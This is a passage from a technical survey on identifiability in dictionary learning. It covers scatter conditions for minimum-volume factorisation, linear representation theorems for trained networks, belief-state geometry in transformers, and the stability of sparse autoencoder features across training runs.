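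The robustness proof first has to rule out such a collapse. If the data include a pure example of each of ten features, an ε below about 16% of the dictionary's smallest singular value is enough. Near the ordinary scatter threshold, this limit falls to about 1.8%. The limit is also tighter when the atoms are nearly dependent, because the smallest singular value is then small.

The next step is to write the true dictionary as the recovered one times a square matrix R, plus a small error. Since the recovered dictionary has no more volume than the true one, the determinant of R can't be much below 1 in absolute value. The rest of the proof uses the wider scatter described earlier to show that R is close to a reordering of the features. This last part tolerates far less noise than the first step.

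Errors in the dictionary also cause errors in the codes. Barbarino and colleagues bound the error in each code by the largest error in an atom plus 2ε, all divided by the smallest singular value of the true dictionary. If that singular value is 0.1, and ε and the atom error are both 0.01, the bound allows an error of 0.3 in a code whose entries sum to only 1.

In practice, ε is unknown, and most algorithms minimise the reconstruction error plus a weighted volume penalty. *Towards Tuning-Free Minimum-Volume Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2023) points out that the best weight in earlier versions depends on the noise level, and proposes a version that removes this dependence. Vu Thanh and Gillis instead maximise the volume of the codes, which avoids the collapse into dependent atoms.

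### Stopping at the wrong optimum

An algorithm can return the wrong features even when the global optimum is unique and correct. In the octagon example from the section on scatter, the latent vectors are sufficiently scattered at t = 0.5, and the true basis has a determinant of 1, compared with 0.889 for the basis turned by 45 degrees. But the turned basis is a local maximum, because every sufficiently small change to its two rows lowers the determinant. Replacing either row with an axis row also lowers it, to 0.667. An algorithm that starts close enough to the turned basis and only accepts improvements will stay there.

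*Unique Sharp Local Minimum in ℓ1-minimization Complete Dictionary Learning* (2019) distinguishes two versions of global identifiability. In the stricter one, every local minimum is also a global minimum, so the starting point doesn't matter. This holds for some other matrix problems, such as low-rank principal component analysis. The volume theorems establish only the weaker version, and their scatter condition doesn't imply the stricter one, since the octagon meets the condition but fails the stricter version.

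The algorithm in *Polytopic Matrix Factorization* comes from earlier work on the simplex. It moves the latent vectors towards a better fit, projects them back into the polytope, updates the dictionary, and repeats. It is not guaranteed to reach the global optimum.

One method for the simplex does have a guarantee, and it uses the ellipsoid from the proofs. It computes every face of the data's convex hull and finds the largest ellipsoid inside the hull. If the latent vectors are sufficiently scattered, this ellipsoid touches each face of the true simplex, and those faces can be identified from the contact points. Abdolali and colleagues note that the method recovers the atoms exactly from noiseless data, but computing all the faces limits it to about ten features. It is also sensitive to noise and outliers.

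### Some features can be unique when others are not

The theorems so far are all-or-nothing, but an analyst may care about only one feature. Gillis and Rajkó (2022), in *Partial Identifiability for Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, ask when a single atom must appear in every exact non-negative factorisation with k features. They prove that two conditions are enough:

- Some data point contains only that feature.
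- On the coordinates where the atom is zero, the other k − 1 atoms are linearly independent.

For example, suppose the atoms are (2, 1, 1, 0, 0), (2, 3, 1, 2, 1) and (2, 1, 3, 2, 2), and each also occurs as a data point. The first atom is zero in the last two coordinates, where the others are (2, 1) and (2, 2). These two vectors are linearly independent, so the first atom is unique.

The proof relies on the fact that non-negative terms can't cancel. In any rival set of three atoms, only those that are zero in the last two coordinates can therefore contribute to the data point (2, 1, 1, 0, 0). The data have rank 2 on those coordinates, so at least two of the three atoms must be non-zero there. That leaves one atom to produce the point, so it must be a multiple of the point.

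The other two atoms aren't unique. Since they are positive wherever the first atom is, we can subtract half of the first from the second, which gives (1, 2.5, 0.5, 2, 1), and increase the first feature's coefficients to compensate. More generally, an atom can't be unique if it is non-zero everywhere that another atom is.

If we remove the fifth coordinate, the first atom, now (2, 1, 1, 0), also stops being unique. The atoms (1, 1, 0, 0), (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 2) then fit the same data, and the point that seemed pure becomes the sum of the first two. Yet Gillis and Rajkó noted that every factorisation close to the original still contains (2, 1, 1, 0), so a test that made small changes to the factorisation would wrongly suggest that this atom is unique.

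Rerunning an algorithm from different starting points can reveal such alternatives, but in general won't find them all. The methods that Gillis and Rajkó cite for mapping the full set of solutions work for up to four components. Their own algorithm takes one factorisation and checks which atoms it can certify, using each certified atom to help certify the rest.

### Testing the scatter condition

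The test for whether a set of non-negative codes is sufficiently scattered uses all vectors whose entries sum to 1 and whose inner product with every code is at least zero. These are the possible rows of W when each feature's coefficients are scaled to sum to 1 across the data set. The codes pass if none of these vectors is longer than 1 and only the axis vectors have length exactly 1.

The test is therefore to find the longest vector in a polytope. The longest vector is always at a corner, but the number of corners can grow exponentially with the number of features, and the problem is NP-hard. Fu and colleagues describe a heuristic that repeatedly replaces the squared length with a linear approximation. The codes fail the test if the heuristic finds a vector longer than 1, but it can miss such a vector, so finding none doesn't prove that they pass.

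*Checking the Sufficiently Scattered Condition using a Global Non-Convex Optimization Software* (Gillis and Luce, 2024) gives the first exact test. It begins with a quick check of whether the codes' convex hull contains the centre of each face of the simplex, which requires solving only k systems of linear inequalities. If the codes pass, the commercial optimiser Gurobi searches for a vector longer than 1. It divides the space into boxes, bounds the length in each box, and discards boxes that can't contain such a vector. The search stops as soon as it finds one, so it rejects badly scattered codes quickly.

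Gillis and Luce tried this on random codes, with ten data points per feature, 20 runs per setting and a limit of five minutes. Some of the results were:

| Features | Non-zeros per code | Average time in seconds | Runs that hit the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 10 | 6 | 6.3 | 0 |
| 15 | 4 | 26 | 0 |
| 15 | 8 | 301 | 20 |
| 20 | 3 | 31 | 0 |
| 20 | 4 | 293 | 16 |
| 20 | 6 | 301 | 20 |

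A run that hits the limit has found no violation. Gillis and Luce take this as a sign that the condition probably holds, but it is not a proof. The hardest cases are those that barely pass or barely fail. Twenty features are enough for some hyperspectral images and small topic models, but a dictionary of 4,096 atoms is far too large to check.

Random sparse codes do not always pass. Fu and colleagues report that they almost always do once each feature is zero in k − 1 data points, but this can't be right as stated. With three features, that would put two points on each edge of the triangle of codes. The hull contains the midpoint of an edge only if the two points lie on opposite sides of it, which happens half the time for random values. The chance that this happens on all three edges is about one in eight. In Gillis and Luce's tests with five data points per feature, many sets of sparse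 codes failed.

### Testing estimates instead of the true codes

The true latent vectors are unknown, so Gillis and Luce could only test the codes that a minimum-volume algorithm had estimated from five standard hyperspectral images. Jasper Ridge (four materials), Urban (six) and San Diego Airport (seven) passed the full test, each within 15 seconds. Samson (three) failed the quick check, while Terrain (four) passed it but failed the full test.

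Gillis and Luce describe the three passes as the first guarantee of uniqueness for real hyperspectral images. The guarantee applies to the reconstructed image A′S′, the estimated dictionary times the estimated codes. If the measurements had been exactly A′S′, no other factorisation would have had as small a volume. The estimated materials could still differ from the real ones.

As with the octagon at t = 0.4, the estimated codes can pass the test when the true codes would fail it. Suppose an image contains three materials and every pixel has one of the codes (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.2, 0.6). The smallest triangle around the data has its corners at these three kinds of pixel, so the estimated codes are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). These meet even the strict requirement of a pure example for each feature, but each estimated material is a mixture of 60% of one true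 material and 20% of each of the other two. The method shrinks the triangle until the data touch its sides, so it tends to create the zeros that the test checks for.

A failed test can be more informative. If the fit is exact, k is right, the atoms are independent and the algorithm has reached the global optimum, then the estimate would recover sufficiently scattered true codes and pass the test. So a failure means that at least one of these assumptions is false or that the true codes aren't scattered enough. For Samson and Terrain, we can't tell which from the test alone, because the measurements are noisy and the algorithm may have stopped at a local optimum.

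## Do trained networks carry the latent variables in a form the theorems can use?

A network receives text or images that depend on the latent variables in complicated ways, and its layers then apply further nonlinear transformations. Let h(z) be the activation vector for latent vector z. The dictionary theorems apply if h(z) = Az for some matrix A, whose columns are then the atoms. Most network architectures don't guarantee this linear form, so it has to come from training.

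### Why a softmax output favours linearity

The opening section mentioned that the last layers of two ideal language models differ only by an invertible matrix. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, give a short proof. A model with a softmax output gives label y a probability proportional to exp(u_y · h), where h is the last-layer activation and u_y is a weight vector for that label. The log-odds between labels y and y′ are therefore (u_y − u_y′) · h. If another model with activations h′ and weights v assigns the same probabilities, then for every input

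(u_y − u_y′) · h = (v_y − v_y′) · h′.

Each pair of labels gives one linear equation. With m neurons, m pairs with linearly independent weight differences are enough to write h′ as a matrix times h. This takes at least m + 1 labels, and a language model has tens of thousands, one for each token in its vocabulary.

Roeder and colleagues compared four sizes of the language model GPT-2 on about 2,000 sentences. The last layers of different models were more closely related by linear maps than the earlier layers were. The theorem doesn't strictly cover this test, because the models have different widths. It also doesn't cover the earlier layers, where researchers often train sparse autoencoders.

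*Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process* (Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues, 2024) points out that this result compares learned representations only with each other. Relating them to the latent variables requires a model of how the data arise. The paper credits *Contrastive Learning Inverts the Data Generating Process* (2021) with a result that relates the two for contrastive learning, which trains a network to give similar representations to related inputs. If the latent vectors lie on a sphere and meet certain other conditions, the network recovers them up to a linear map.

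Reizinger and colleagues extend this to ordinary classification. In their model, each class has a centre on the sphere, and the latent vectors of its members cluster around that centre. If there are enough centres and they are spread widely, a classifier with the lowest possible loss again recovers the latent vectors up to a linear map. The labels don't have to be meaningful, and the theorem still holds if every training image is its own class.

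However, these results don't fit sparse features well, because a smooth distribution on a sphere almost never produces a coordinate of exactly zero. *Complete or Sparse* (Zhou and Klindt, 2026) replaces the sphere with two other models of the data.

### Labels before features, or features before labels

In both models, an invertible function turns the latent vector into the input, and the log-odds between any two labels are linear in the latent vector. The models differ in whether they generate the label or the latent vector first.

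In the generative model, the label comes first, as when someone decides to write a 7 and then writes it. Each of the k features is non-negative and follows an exponential distribution whose rate depends on the label. By Bayes' rule, the log-odds are linear in the features, provided all labels are equally likely and the product of the rates is the same for every label.

In the discriminative model, the features z are drawn first, from any distribution, and a labeller then assigns a label based on them. The label depends on the features only through d linear combinations, Mz, where M is a d by k measurement matrix.

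The effective dimension d is the number of independent directions in latent space along which the label probabilities change. In the generative model, d equals k.

The theorems apply only to features in which the log-odds are linear, and they show that a network represents these features linearly. If we described a feature by its cube instead, the log-odds would no longer be linear in that description, so the theorems would not apply to it. The features the theorems cover may or may not be the concepts that interest an analyst.

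### Enough neurons, or too few

Zhou and Klindt first prove that if the network has at least d neurons in its last layer, every optimum has the form

h(z) = Az + ν(z),

where ν(z) has no effect on the predicted probabilities. The proof uses the log-odds equations again. A linear representation with d neurons can match the true probabilities exactly, so every optimal network must also match them. Its log-odds are then linear in z, which forces the part of h(z) that affects them to be linear in z too.

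The remaining part, ν(z), can be any function, and it plays the same role as the ignored number in Sevetlidis's argument. A sparse autoencoder reconstructs the whole activation, so it has to model ν(z) as well.

With fewer than d neurons, the best representation is generically nonlinear. Suppose it were linear. Then A would map some direction in latent space to zero, and the network would make the same prediction all along a line in that direction even though the correct label probabilities change. At an optimum, no small change to the activation at any single point can improve the prediction there. Zhou and Klindt show that, apart from special coincidences, this can hold all along the line only if every label has the same weight vector. Such a network would ignore its input, and a better linear network is easy to find.

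An experiment tested this with eight features, 64 labels and between two and ten neurons. With two, four or six neurons, a nonlinear encoder predicted the labels better than a linear one for all three latent distributions used. With eight or ten, both predicted them almost perfectly. The encoders received the latent vectors directly, so the experiment shows when linear encoders stop being optimal, but not whether a network can undo nonlinear mixing. It also doesn't measure how nonlinear the better encoders were.

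This is a problem for the simplest form of the superposition hypothesis. If a language model has more concepts than dimensions, and each concept affects the next token in its own independent way, then d exceeds m, and the best last layer does not have the form Az.

### More features than neurons

The representation can still be linear if the labels depend on fewer combinations than there are features. If three features affect the label only through z₁ + z₃ and z₂ + z₃, two neurons are enough, one for each combination. The columns of M are then (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), the same three atoms as in earlier examples.

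The latent vectors (2, 2, 0) and (0, 0, 2) both have the measurement (2, 2), so they lead to the same label probabilities. Training therefore does not push the network to distinguish them. But if only one feature is active at a time, the vector (2, 2, 0) never occurs, and we can infer (0, 0, 2) from the measurement.

Zhou and Klindt's general theorem concerns latent vectors with at most s non-zeros and a measurement matrix M whose spark exceeds 2s. If A maps a vector to zero, that vector has no effect on the log-odds, so M maps it to zero too. Both matrices have rank d, so they map exactly the same vectors to zero. Therefore A = BM for some matrix B that loses no information, and A has the same spark as M. Because that spark exceeds 2s, no two latent vectors with at most s non-zeros produce activations with the same linear part.

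This only partly explains why sparse autoencoders work, although Zhou and Klindt present it as an explanation. The theorem shows that the codes are unique given A, but an autoencoder has to learn A from the activations. The dictionary theorems discussed earlier could fill this gap in principle, but they need enormous amounts of data. The matrix B can also change the angles between atoms, so two atoms that are far apart in M may be nearly parallel in A. A little noise could then cause large errors in the codes.

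Their experiment had 16 features, eight neurons, and one to three active features per data point. Decoding the activations with the learned A and a sparsity penalty recovered the latent vectors almost perfectly. Ordinary linear decoding explained only about half of the variance, as expected with half as many neurons as features. Dictionary learning, which has to find the atoms itself, reached an average correlation of about 0.86 with the true features when one was active at a time, and did worse with two or three.

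The 0.86 is surprisingly low, because we can read the atoms directly off data with one active feature per point. The shortfall must therefore come from the learning method rather than the data. The encoder was also linear by design and received the latent vectors directly, so this was an easier case than a real network.

### One feature per neuron

A representation of the form Az doesn't determine which axes are the features. Zhou and Klindt also prove that single neurons can match single features in the generative model, without any dictionary learning. The proof assumes that the last layer has exactly as many neurons as there are features, that its activations can't be negative, and that training finds a network with the lowest energy, meaning the smallest average squared activation, among those that predict the labels perfectly. It also holds the total variance within classes fixed, because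 otherwise a network could lower its energy by shrinking its activations and enlarging its output weights.

Since the features can take any non-negative values and the activations can't be negative, no entry of A is negative. So a neuron can add features but not subtract them, and adding them takes more energy. For example, if two independent features each have mean 1 and variance 1 within a class, a neuron that responds to one of them has an average squared activation of 2. A neuron that computes (z₁ + z₂)/√2 also has variance 1, but its mean is √2, so its average squared activation is 3. The network that uses the least energy therefore gives each neuron a single feature.

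The experiments used five features, five neurons and 100 classes. Every version of the network recovered the features almost perfectly up to a linear map. To test for single-feature neurons, Zhou and Klindt matched each feature with a neuron and averaged the correlations. Without weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, networks with a linear output kept mixing the features. Networks with a ReLU output, which sets negative values to zero, separated them slowly, and weight decay helped:

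| Weight decay | Runs reaching 0.90, out of 10 | Median final correlation | Median updates to reach 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 0.878 | 640,000 |
| 0.003 | 7 | 0.946 | 569,000 |
| 0.01 | 9 | 0.993 | 297,000 |
| 0.03 | 10 | 0.987 | 133,500 |

Non-negative activations mattered less than the theorem suggests. With weight decay of 0.03, a network with a linear output reached 0.968, close to the ReLU network's 0.994 in the same comparison.

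The features' signs mattered much more. When Zhou and Klindt flipped each feature's sign at random with probability 0.1, the correlation fell to 0.770, and with probability 0.5 it fell to 0.049. This is probably because the labels then depend only on the features' absolute values, so the network learns those instead. A feature's absolute value is uncorrelated with the feature itself when half the signs are flipped, and the correlation can't exceed 0.8 when a tenth are. The network may therefore have separated the absolute values quite well, but the test measured correlation with the signed features.

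The theorem can't apply to a language model whose neurons respond to several unrelated things, like the neuron in the opening section that responds to both academic citations and Korean text. At least one of the theorem's assumptions must fail for such a model, and the most obvious candidate is the assumption that there are exactly as many neurons as features.

### Tests on real networks and brains

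The true features of real networks are unknown, so Zhou and Klindt tested an indirect prediction. If two systems have both recovered the true features in single neurons, a clearly interpretable neuron in one should have a counterpart in the other. They scored each neuron with an automatic measure of interpretability and measured its strongest correlation with any neuron in the other system.

In all 12 comparisons among four vision models, more interpretable neurons had closer counterparts. The pattern was weaker in three small language models (GPT-2, Pythia-70m and TinyLlama) tested on the 100,000 most frequent words in Wikipedia. In recordings from the visual cortex of two macaques, with 110 neurons in one animal and 58 in the other, the correlations between a neuron's interpretability and the closeness of its best match were 0.158 and 0.135, and neither was statistically significant (p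 = 0.10 and p = 0.31).

These results only weakly support the theorems. Neurons that respond strongly and reliably might score well on both measures whether or not they represent true features, and the tests don't check whether activations are linear in any latent variables.

### Beliefs as points in a simplex

The belief states of a hidden Markov model are latent vectors that must lie in a known polytope. A hidden Markov model moves at random between hidden states and emits tokens as it goes. Someone who sees only the tokens can't be sure of the current state but can calculate the probability of each state, and this list of probabilities is called a belief state. With three hidden states, a belief state is three non-negative numbers that add up to 1, so it is a point in a triangle.

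If activations are linear in these beliefs, the model is the same as for hyperspectral images, with hidden states in place of materials and their probabilities in place of proportions. Sparsity would be the wrong assumption, because an uncertain predictor gives many states a substantial probability.

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained a small transformer on text from a process with three hidden states. The ideal beliefs for this process form a fractal inside the triangle. Linear regression from the 64-dimensional activations to the beliefs recovered the fractal, including on held-out inputs. When they shuffled which belief belonged to which input, the pattern collapsed to a point.

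In a second process, different beliefs often imply the same probabilities for the next token. The transformer still represented these beliefs differently, although the regression could recover them only from the activations of all layers combined. Distances between the recovered beliefs correlated closely with distances between the true beliefs (R² = 0.95), but much less with distances between next-token probabilities (R² = 0.31).

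Zhou and Klindt's theorem doesn't predict this result. The probability of the next token is linear in the beliefs, but the log-odds, which a softmax needs, generally aren't. Shai and colleagues also mention a hand-built transformer that solves the second task perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly. Linear beliefs therefore seem to result from ordinary training rather than being necessary for accurate prediction.

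### The same text can have different hidden states

Even if a network represents beliefs perfectly linearly, those beliefs may not determine the hidden states. Suppose a process has two states, A and B. At each step it emits a token that names the current state correctly 80% of the time, then switches state with probability 10%. Because the process might switch, an observer is never more than 90% sure of the next state.

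We can define new states A′, meaning "A with probability 0.9", and B′, meaning "A with probability 0.1". Every belief is a mixture of these two, and a hidden Markov model with states A′ and B′ generates the same text. A belief of 0.7 in A becomes a belief of 0.75 in A′. Each set of beliefs is a linear function of the other, so a network that represents one linearly also represents the other linearly.

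Shai and colleagues note that infinitely many hidden Markov models can generate the same process, and expect transformers to represent the beliefs of a minimal one. But both models here have two states, so minimality doesn't distinguish them. A volume criterion would select the shortest segment that contains all the beliefs, which runs from about 0.13 to 0.87 and matches neither model. It fails because, as described earlier, a simplex with two corners is unique only if the data include both corners.

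### Belief states in pretrained language models

Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, gave six open language models long strings of letters from 40 hidden Markov models. The language models had no further training and had to infer each process from the string. Linear regression predicted the ideal beliefs from the activations, with R² between 0.83 and 0.99 at the best layer.

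Part of this accuracy has another explanation. Balcells and colleagues also fed the models strings in which each letter depended on at most the one before it. For three of the four families of processes, regression could still predict the original process's beliefs about the recent letters surprisingly well, though the real strings gave higher scores in most cases. When the researchers edited the activations to match a different belief, the model's predictions moved towards those implied by the new belief, while inserting a random belief had no such effect. The edits also changed the information about the next token, and that change alone may explain the shift in predictions.

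Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, used readable text instead of letter strings. A language model wrote the text while an artificial hidden variable, which moved around a ring of eight states, subtly influenced its word choice. Jerpelea then trained a transformer with 110 million parameters on this text, and regression on its activations predicted the ideal beliefs with an R² of 0.49. The R² was 0.41 for a transformer trained on text in which the variable could jump between any two states, so most of the accuracy came from recognising the states and only a little from knowing how they follow one another.

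In all these experiments, the researchers knew the right beliefs and looked for them. In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) searched for simplices in the language model Gemma-2-9B without knowing what they might represent. The method sorted the 16,384 atoms of a sparse autoencoder into groups, each lying close to a low-dimensional subspace, and fitted a simplex to each group's contribution to the activations. The fit used a nonlinear network, so the uniqueness theorems for simplices don't apply. The search produced 13 candidate simplices with three or four corners, compared with three candidates from random groups of the same sizes.

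A group of features can trace out a simplex even if the position inside it has no special meaning. Levinson therefore tested whether that position predicted the next token better than any single feature in the group. Five of the 13 candidates passed near the corners or in the interior, and two of those passed in both places. None of the random groups passed.

The contrast between five and zero could be due to chance. If all 16 groups had been equally likely to pass, all five that passed would have been real candidates about 29% of the time. The test also favours the simplex, because a position in a triangle consists of two independent numbers, which can combine information from several features without representing probabilities.

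Only one candidate also had support from steering. Its corners seemed to correspond to the third, first and second person. Pushing activations towards a chosen corner produced text of the right kind 42% of the time, compared with 15% to 36% for the random groups. But the language model Levinson used as a judge rarely recognised text from the second-person corner, and the predictive advantage disappeared in the interior of the triangle. The clearest evidence is therefore for a line between the first and third person. Levinson had left two-cornered shapes out of the search because they can't be told apart from an ordinary linear feature.

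## Do sparse autoencoders find the same features each time?

Levinson's search for simplices started from the atoms of a single sparse autoencoder. Training begins from random weights set by a number called the seed, so a different seed might have produced different atoms. Researchers measure how stable the atoms are between runs by training twice on the same activations.

### Two studies with opposite conclusions

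An autoencoder's atoms have no natural order, so comparing two autoencoders requires first pairing their atoms. Researchers usually use the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. Similarity is the cosine of the angle between two atoms, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two TopK autoencoders, each with 32,768 atoms, on the sixth feed-forward layer of Pythia-160M, a small open language model. Both were trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. Each feature has an atom in the decoder and a row of weights in the encoder that detects it. They paired the features of the two autoencoders once by atoms and once by encoder weights, and counted a feature as shared only if both pairings matched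 it to the same feature, with a cosine of at least 0.7 each time. The two autoencoders shared 42% of their features. On the language model Llama 3 8B, two autoencoders with 131,000 atoms each shared only 30%.

Even with nine seeds, about 35% of an autoencoder's features had no counterpart in any of the other eight autoencoders. Many of these unmatched features had clear meanings. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its closest available match in another run was almost unrelated. Paulo and Belrose concluded that an autoencoder gives a useful decomposition of the activations, but not a complete list of the features that the model uses.

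Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that consistency can be high and that researchers should routinely measure it. They trained autoencoders with 16,384 atoms on the residual stream of Pythia-160M, using 500 million tokens and three seeds. They measured consistency as the average cosine between paired atoms, ignoring sign. TopK autoencoders scored 0.82, and larger ones on the language model Gemma-2-2B scored 0.79. Random directions in Pythia's 768 dimensions would score about 0.15.

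### Why the numbers differ

The average cosine can be 0.82 even when many features have no close counterpart. If 80% of pairs had a cosine of 0.95 and the rest had 0.3, the average would be 0.82, but a fifth of the features would have no close counterpart. In Song and colleagues' breakdown, 83% of pairs had a cosine above 0.58 and 8% had one below 0.34. So at most 83% would pass Paulo and Belrose's threshold of 0.7 for atoms, and probably fewer would pass if the encoder weights also had to agree.

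Dictionary size also explains part of the gap. Paulo and Belrose found that the fraction of shared features fell as they added atoms or allowed more active features per input, and rose with longer training. Their dictionary was twice as large as the one Song and colleagues used on the same model. Song and colleagues also chose each architecture's sparsity setting by its stability score. For TopK on Pythia, they chose 20 active features, the smallest number they tried. Their result therefore shows how stable an autoencoder's features can be with careful tuning, rather than how stable they typically are.

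Their experiments with known features show why the number of atoms matters. With 160 atoms for 80 true features, the learned atoms matched the true features well (0.95), but two runs matched each other less well (0.77) because several atoms could match the same feature. With too few atoms, each run has to merge or omit features, and runs can differ in how they do so. In a 20-dimensional test with 80 atoms for 800 true features, two runs scored 0.62. Random directions would score about 0.53 in so few dimensions, so even 0.62 overstates the agreement.

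The two studies also disagree about architecture. Song and colleagues' scores for four common types were:

| Type of autoencoder | Pythia-160M | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Gated (separate weights decide whether a feature is active) | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| JumpReLU (each feature has a learned threshold) | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| ReLU with an ℓ1 penalty | 0.47 | 0.57 |

Paulo and Belrose found the reverse on GPT-2, where autoencoders with an ℓ1 penalty were more stable than TopK. One possible reason is the number of dead features, which almost never activate. Reconstruction barely trains a dead feature, so it stays close to its random starting direction and has no close match in another run. On Pythia, Song and colleagues' ℓ1 autoencoders had many dead features, while their TopK autoencoders had few. The large change for JumpReLU between the two models also suggests that stability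 depends on the whole training set-up, not just the architecture.

The case for TopK's stability depends on experiments, because Song and colleagues' theoretical argument for it requires something the encoder can't do when the dictionary is overcomplete and k is at least 2. The encoder would have to recover every k-sparse code from the data point that code produces. If it could, the dictionary's spark would exceed 2k, and with enough data, Hillar and Sommer's theorem would make the dictionary unique. But the encoder is a linear map E followed by a TopK rule, so each feature would have to respond to its own atom with strength 1 and to every other atom with strength 0. EA, where A is the dictionary matrix, would then have to be the identity matrix. With 16,384 atoms in 768 dimensions, EA has rank at most 768, so it can't be the identity.

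### Common features are more stable than rare ones

Both studies found that the most frequently active features tend to reappear. In Song and colleagues' TopK autoencoders on Pythia, features active on fewer than 2.4 tokens per million had an average cosine similarity of 0.51 with their partners. The average was 0.84 for features active on 54 to 1,200 tokens per million, and 0.96 for the 33 most common features.

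The unstable features may also matter less. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, estimated how likely each feature was to have a similar counterpart in a new run. Across several models, layers and dictionary sizes, the stable features carried most of the information needed to reconstruct activations and predict text. The unstable ones had little individual effect and mostly responded to rare surface patterns in text.

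Gerasimov and colleagues also found structure in the unstable features. In a synthetic model, different runs recovered the same low-dimensional subspace but divided it into different atoms. For example, two runs might find the same plane but choose different axes within it. This is the same ambiguity as that of the matrix W, confined to a small part of the representation.

Two features with a low cosine similarity can still respond to the same thing. Song and colleagues had a language model describe paired features and rate how similar the descriptions were. The ratings averaged 8.3 out of 10 for the pairs with the highest cosines and 1.7 for those with the lowest. But one pair with a cosine below 0.34 scored 9, because both features responded to the word "yellow".

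### The same dictionary can give different codes

Comparing atoms leaves out the codes, which determine the features an analyst sees in a given input. The same atoms can give one data point several codes, sometimes with no active features in common. For example, with the atoms (1, 0), (0, 1), (2, 1)/√5 and (1, 2)/√5, the data point (3, 3) has the two-feature codes (3, 3, 0, 0) and (0, 0, √5, √5).

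Nelson and colleagues generalise this kind of example in a theorem in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*. For any k of at least 2, and enough dimensions and atoms, they construct a dictionary with two interchangeable pairs of atoms in one plane. For any continuous encoder whose reconstructions with this dictionary make some use of that plane, another continuous encoder gives the same reconstructions but activates different features on some inputs. A stable dictionary therefore doesn't guarantee stable codes. The theorem doesn't show that trained autoencoders learn such dictionaries, so that has to be measured.

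### An isometry condition for the data that occur

The restricted isometry property, which limits how much a dictionary can stretch or shrink sparse vectors, would rule out such a dictionary, but nobody can check it for every combination of thousands of atoms. Nelson and colleagues use an approximate version that depends on the data. If U is the set of features active in either of two independently drawn inputs, the usual inequality, with some δ below 1, has to hold only for vectors that are zero outside U, rather than for all vectors with up to 2k non-zeros.

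The relaxation is smaller than it may seem. The two inputs are independent, so any two features that are ever active will appear together in some U, and one nearly parallel pair of atoms can still make the condition fail.

To evaluate a dictionary, Nelson and colleagues take the 2k features with the strongest encoder responses to an input, since these are the most likely to be confused. For each of these features, they in effect add up the squared cosines between its atom and the others' atoms, then average the sums. Two atoms with a cosine of 0.5 score 0.25, and perpendicular atoms score 0.

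With 40 active features, the measure covers 80 atoms, and random directions in 768 dimensions would score 79/768, or about 0.10. A TopK autoencoder on Pythia-160M scored 0.18. Penalising the score during training, in a version that also allowed negative codes, lowered it to 0.11. The score is an average, so it can be low even if a few pairs are nearly parallel, and a low score doesn't prove that the condition holds.

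### When two runs must nearly agree

Nelson and colleagues then prove that two autoencoders with the same number of atoms must nearly agree if both satisfy the isometry condition and reconstruct every input to within a small enough error ε. After we reorder the features and flip signs where needed, the atoms and codes of the two runs differ by at most a constant times ε. The theorem also needs varied data:

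- **Rich supports.** For every feature, some two inputs have that feature in common and no other. Any two features also occur in some pair of inputs that have no active features in common.
- **Diverse codes.** Among inputs with the same support, the coefficients vary in all k dimensions, with positive probability density over some region.

The first requirement fails whenever one feature implies another, as Nadal implied tennis in the earlier example.

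The proof resembles Hillar and Sommer's argument about intersecting subspaces, with angles in place of exact equality:

1. Find k sufficiently varied inputs that share one support in the first autoencoder and one in the second. Both autoencoders reconstruct these inputs closely, so the subspaces spanned by the two supports nearly coincide.
2. Two supports that share only one feature span subspaces that meet along that feature's atom. The isometry condition keeps the subspaces well apart elsewhere. The corresponding supports in the second autoencoder must then also share exactly one atom, in nearly the same direction.
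3. Once the atoms match, the isometry condition limits how much two codes for the same input can differ.

Nelson and colleagues found a gap in step 1 of the first published proof while formalising it in the proof checker Lean with the help of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Their original assumption guaranteed varied inputs that shared a support in the first autoencoder, but not necessarily in the second. The density requirement fixes this. The Lean version checks the main argument but assumes a form of the diversity condition instead of deriving it from the density.

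For 40 active features and inputs of length 1, the theorem's formula allows an error of at most about 0.007 on any input, even with perfectly perpendicular atoms. The true limit is usually far lower, because inputs that share a support in the first autoencoder may be divided among a vast number of supports in the second. Typical errors on Pythia were about 0.4, so the theorem doesn't guarantee stability for any autoencoder that Nelson and colleagues trained, though it does indicate which properties should help.

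### Three changes to the autoencoder

Nelson and colleagues changed the standard TopK autoencoder in three ways, adding one change at a time.

**Signed codes.** Ordinary TopK autoencoders use only positive coefficients, so they often learn one atom for a direction and another for its opposite. The first change keeps the k coefficients with the largest absolute values, including negative ones, so one atom can represent both directions.

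**An isometry penalty.** The second change adds the measure of overlap between atoms to the training loss.

An ordinary encoder, with its single matrix, can pick the wrong features even when the dictionary is right, because overlapping atoms interfere with each other. The new, stronger encoder makes five passes. Each pass feeds the previous code through a second learned matrix, which can correct for the interference, then selects the top k again.

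Support overlap measured the stability of codes between runs. It is the number of features active in both runs divided by the number active in either. If each run has 40 active features and 23 are shared, the overlap is 23/57, or about 0.40. The synthetic data were sparse combinations of 4,096 random atoms in 768 dimensions, and the real data were activations from layer 12 of Pythia-160M. All the autoencoders had 4,096 atoms and 40 active features.

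| Version | Synthetic: support overlap | Synthetic: squared error | Pythia: support overlap | Pythia: atom similarity | Pythia: squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK baseline | 0.113 | 0.447 | 0.398 | 0.813 | 0.166 |
| Signed codes | 0.487 | 0.318 | 0.631 | 0.873 | 0.177 |
| Signed codes and penalty | 0.487 | 0.318 | 0.526 | 0.858 | 0.179 |
| All three changes | 0.997 | 0.001 | 0.375 | 0.797 | 0.148 |

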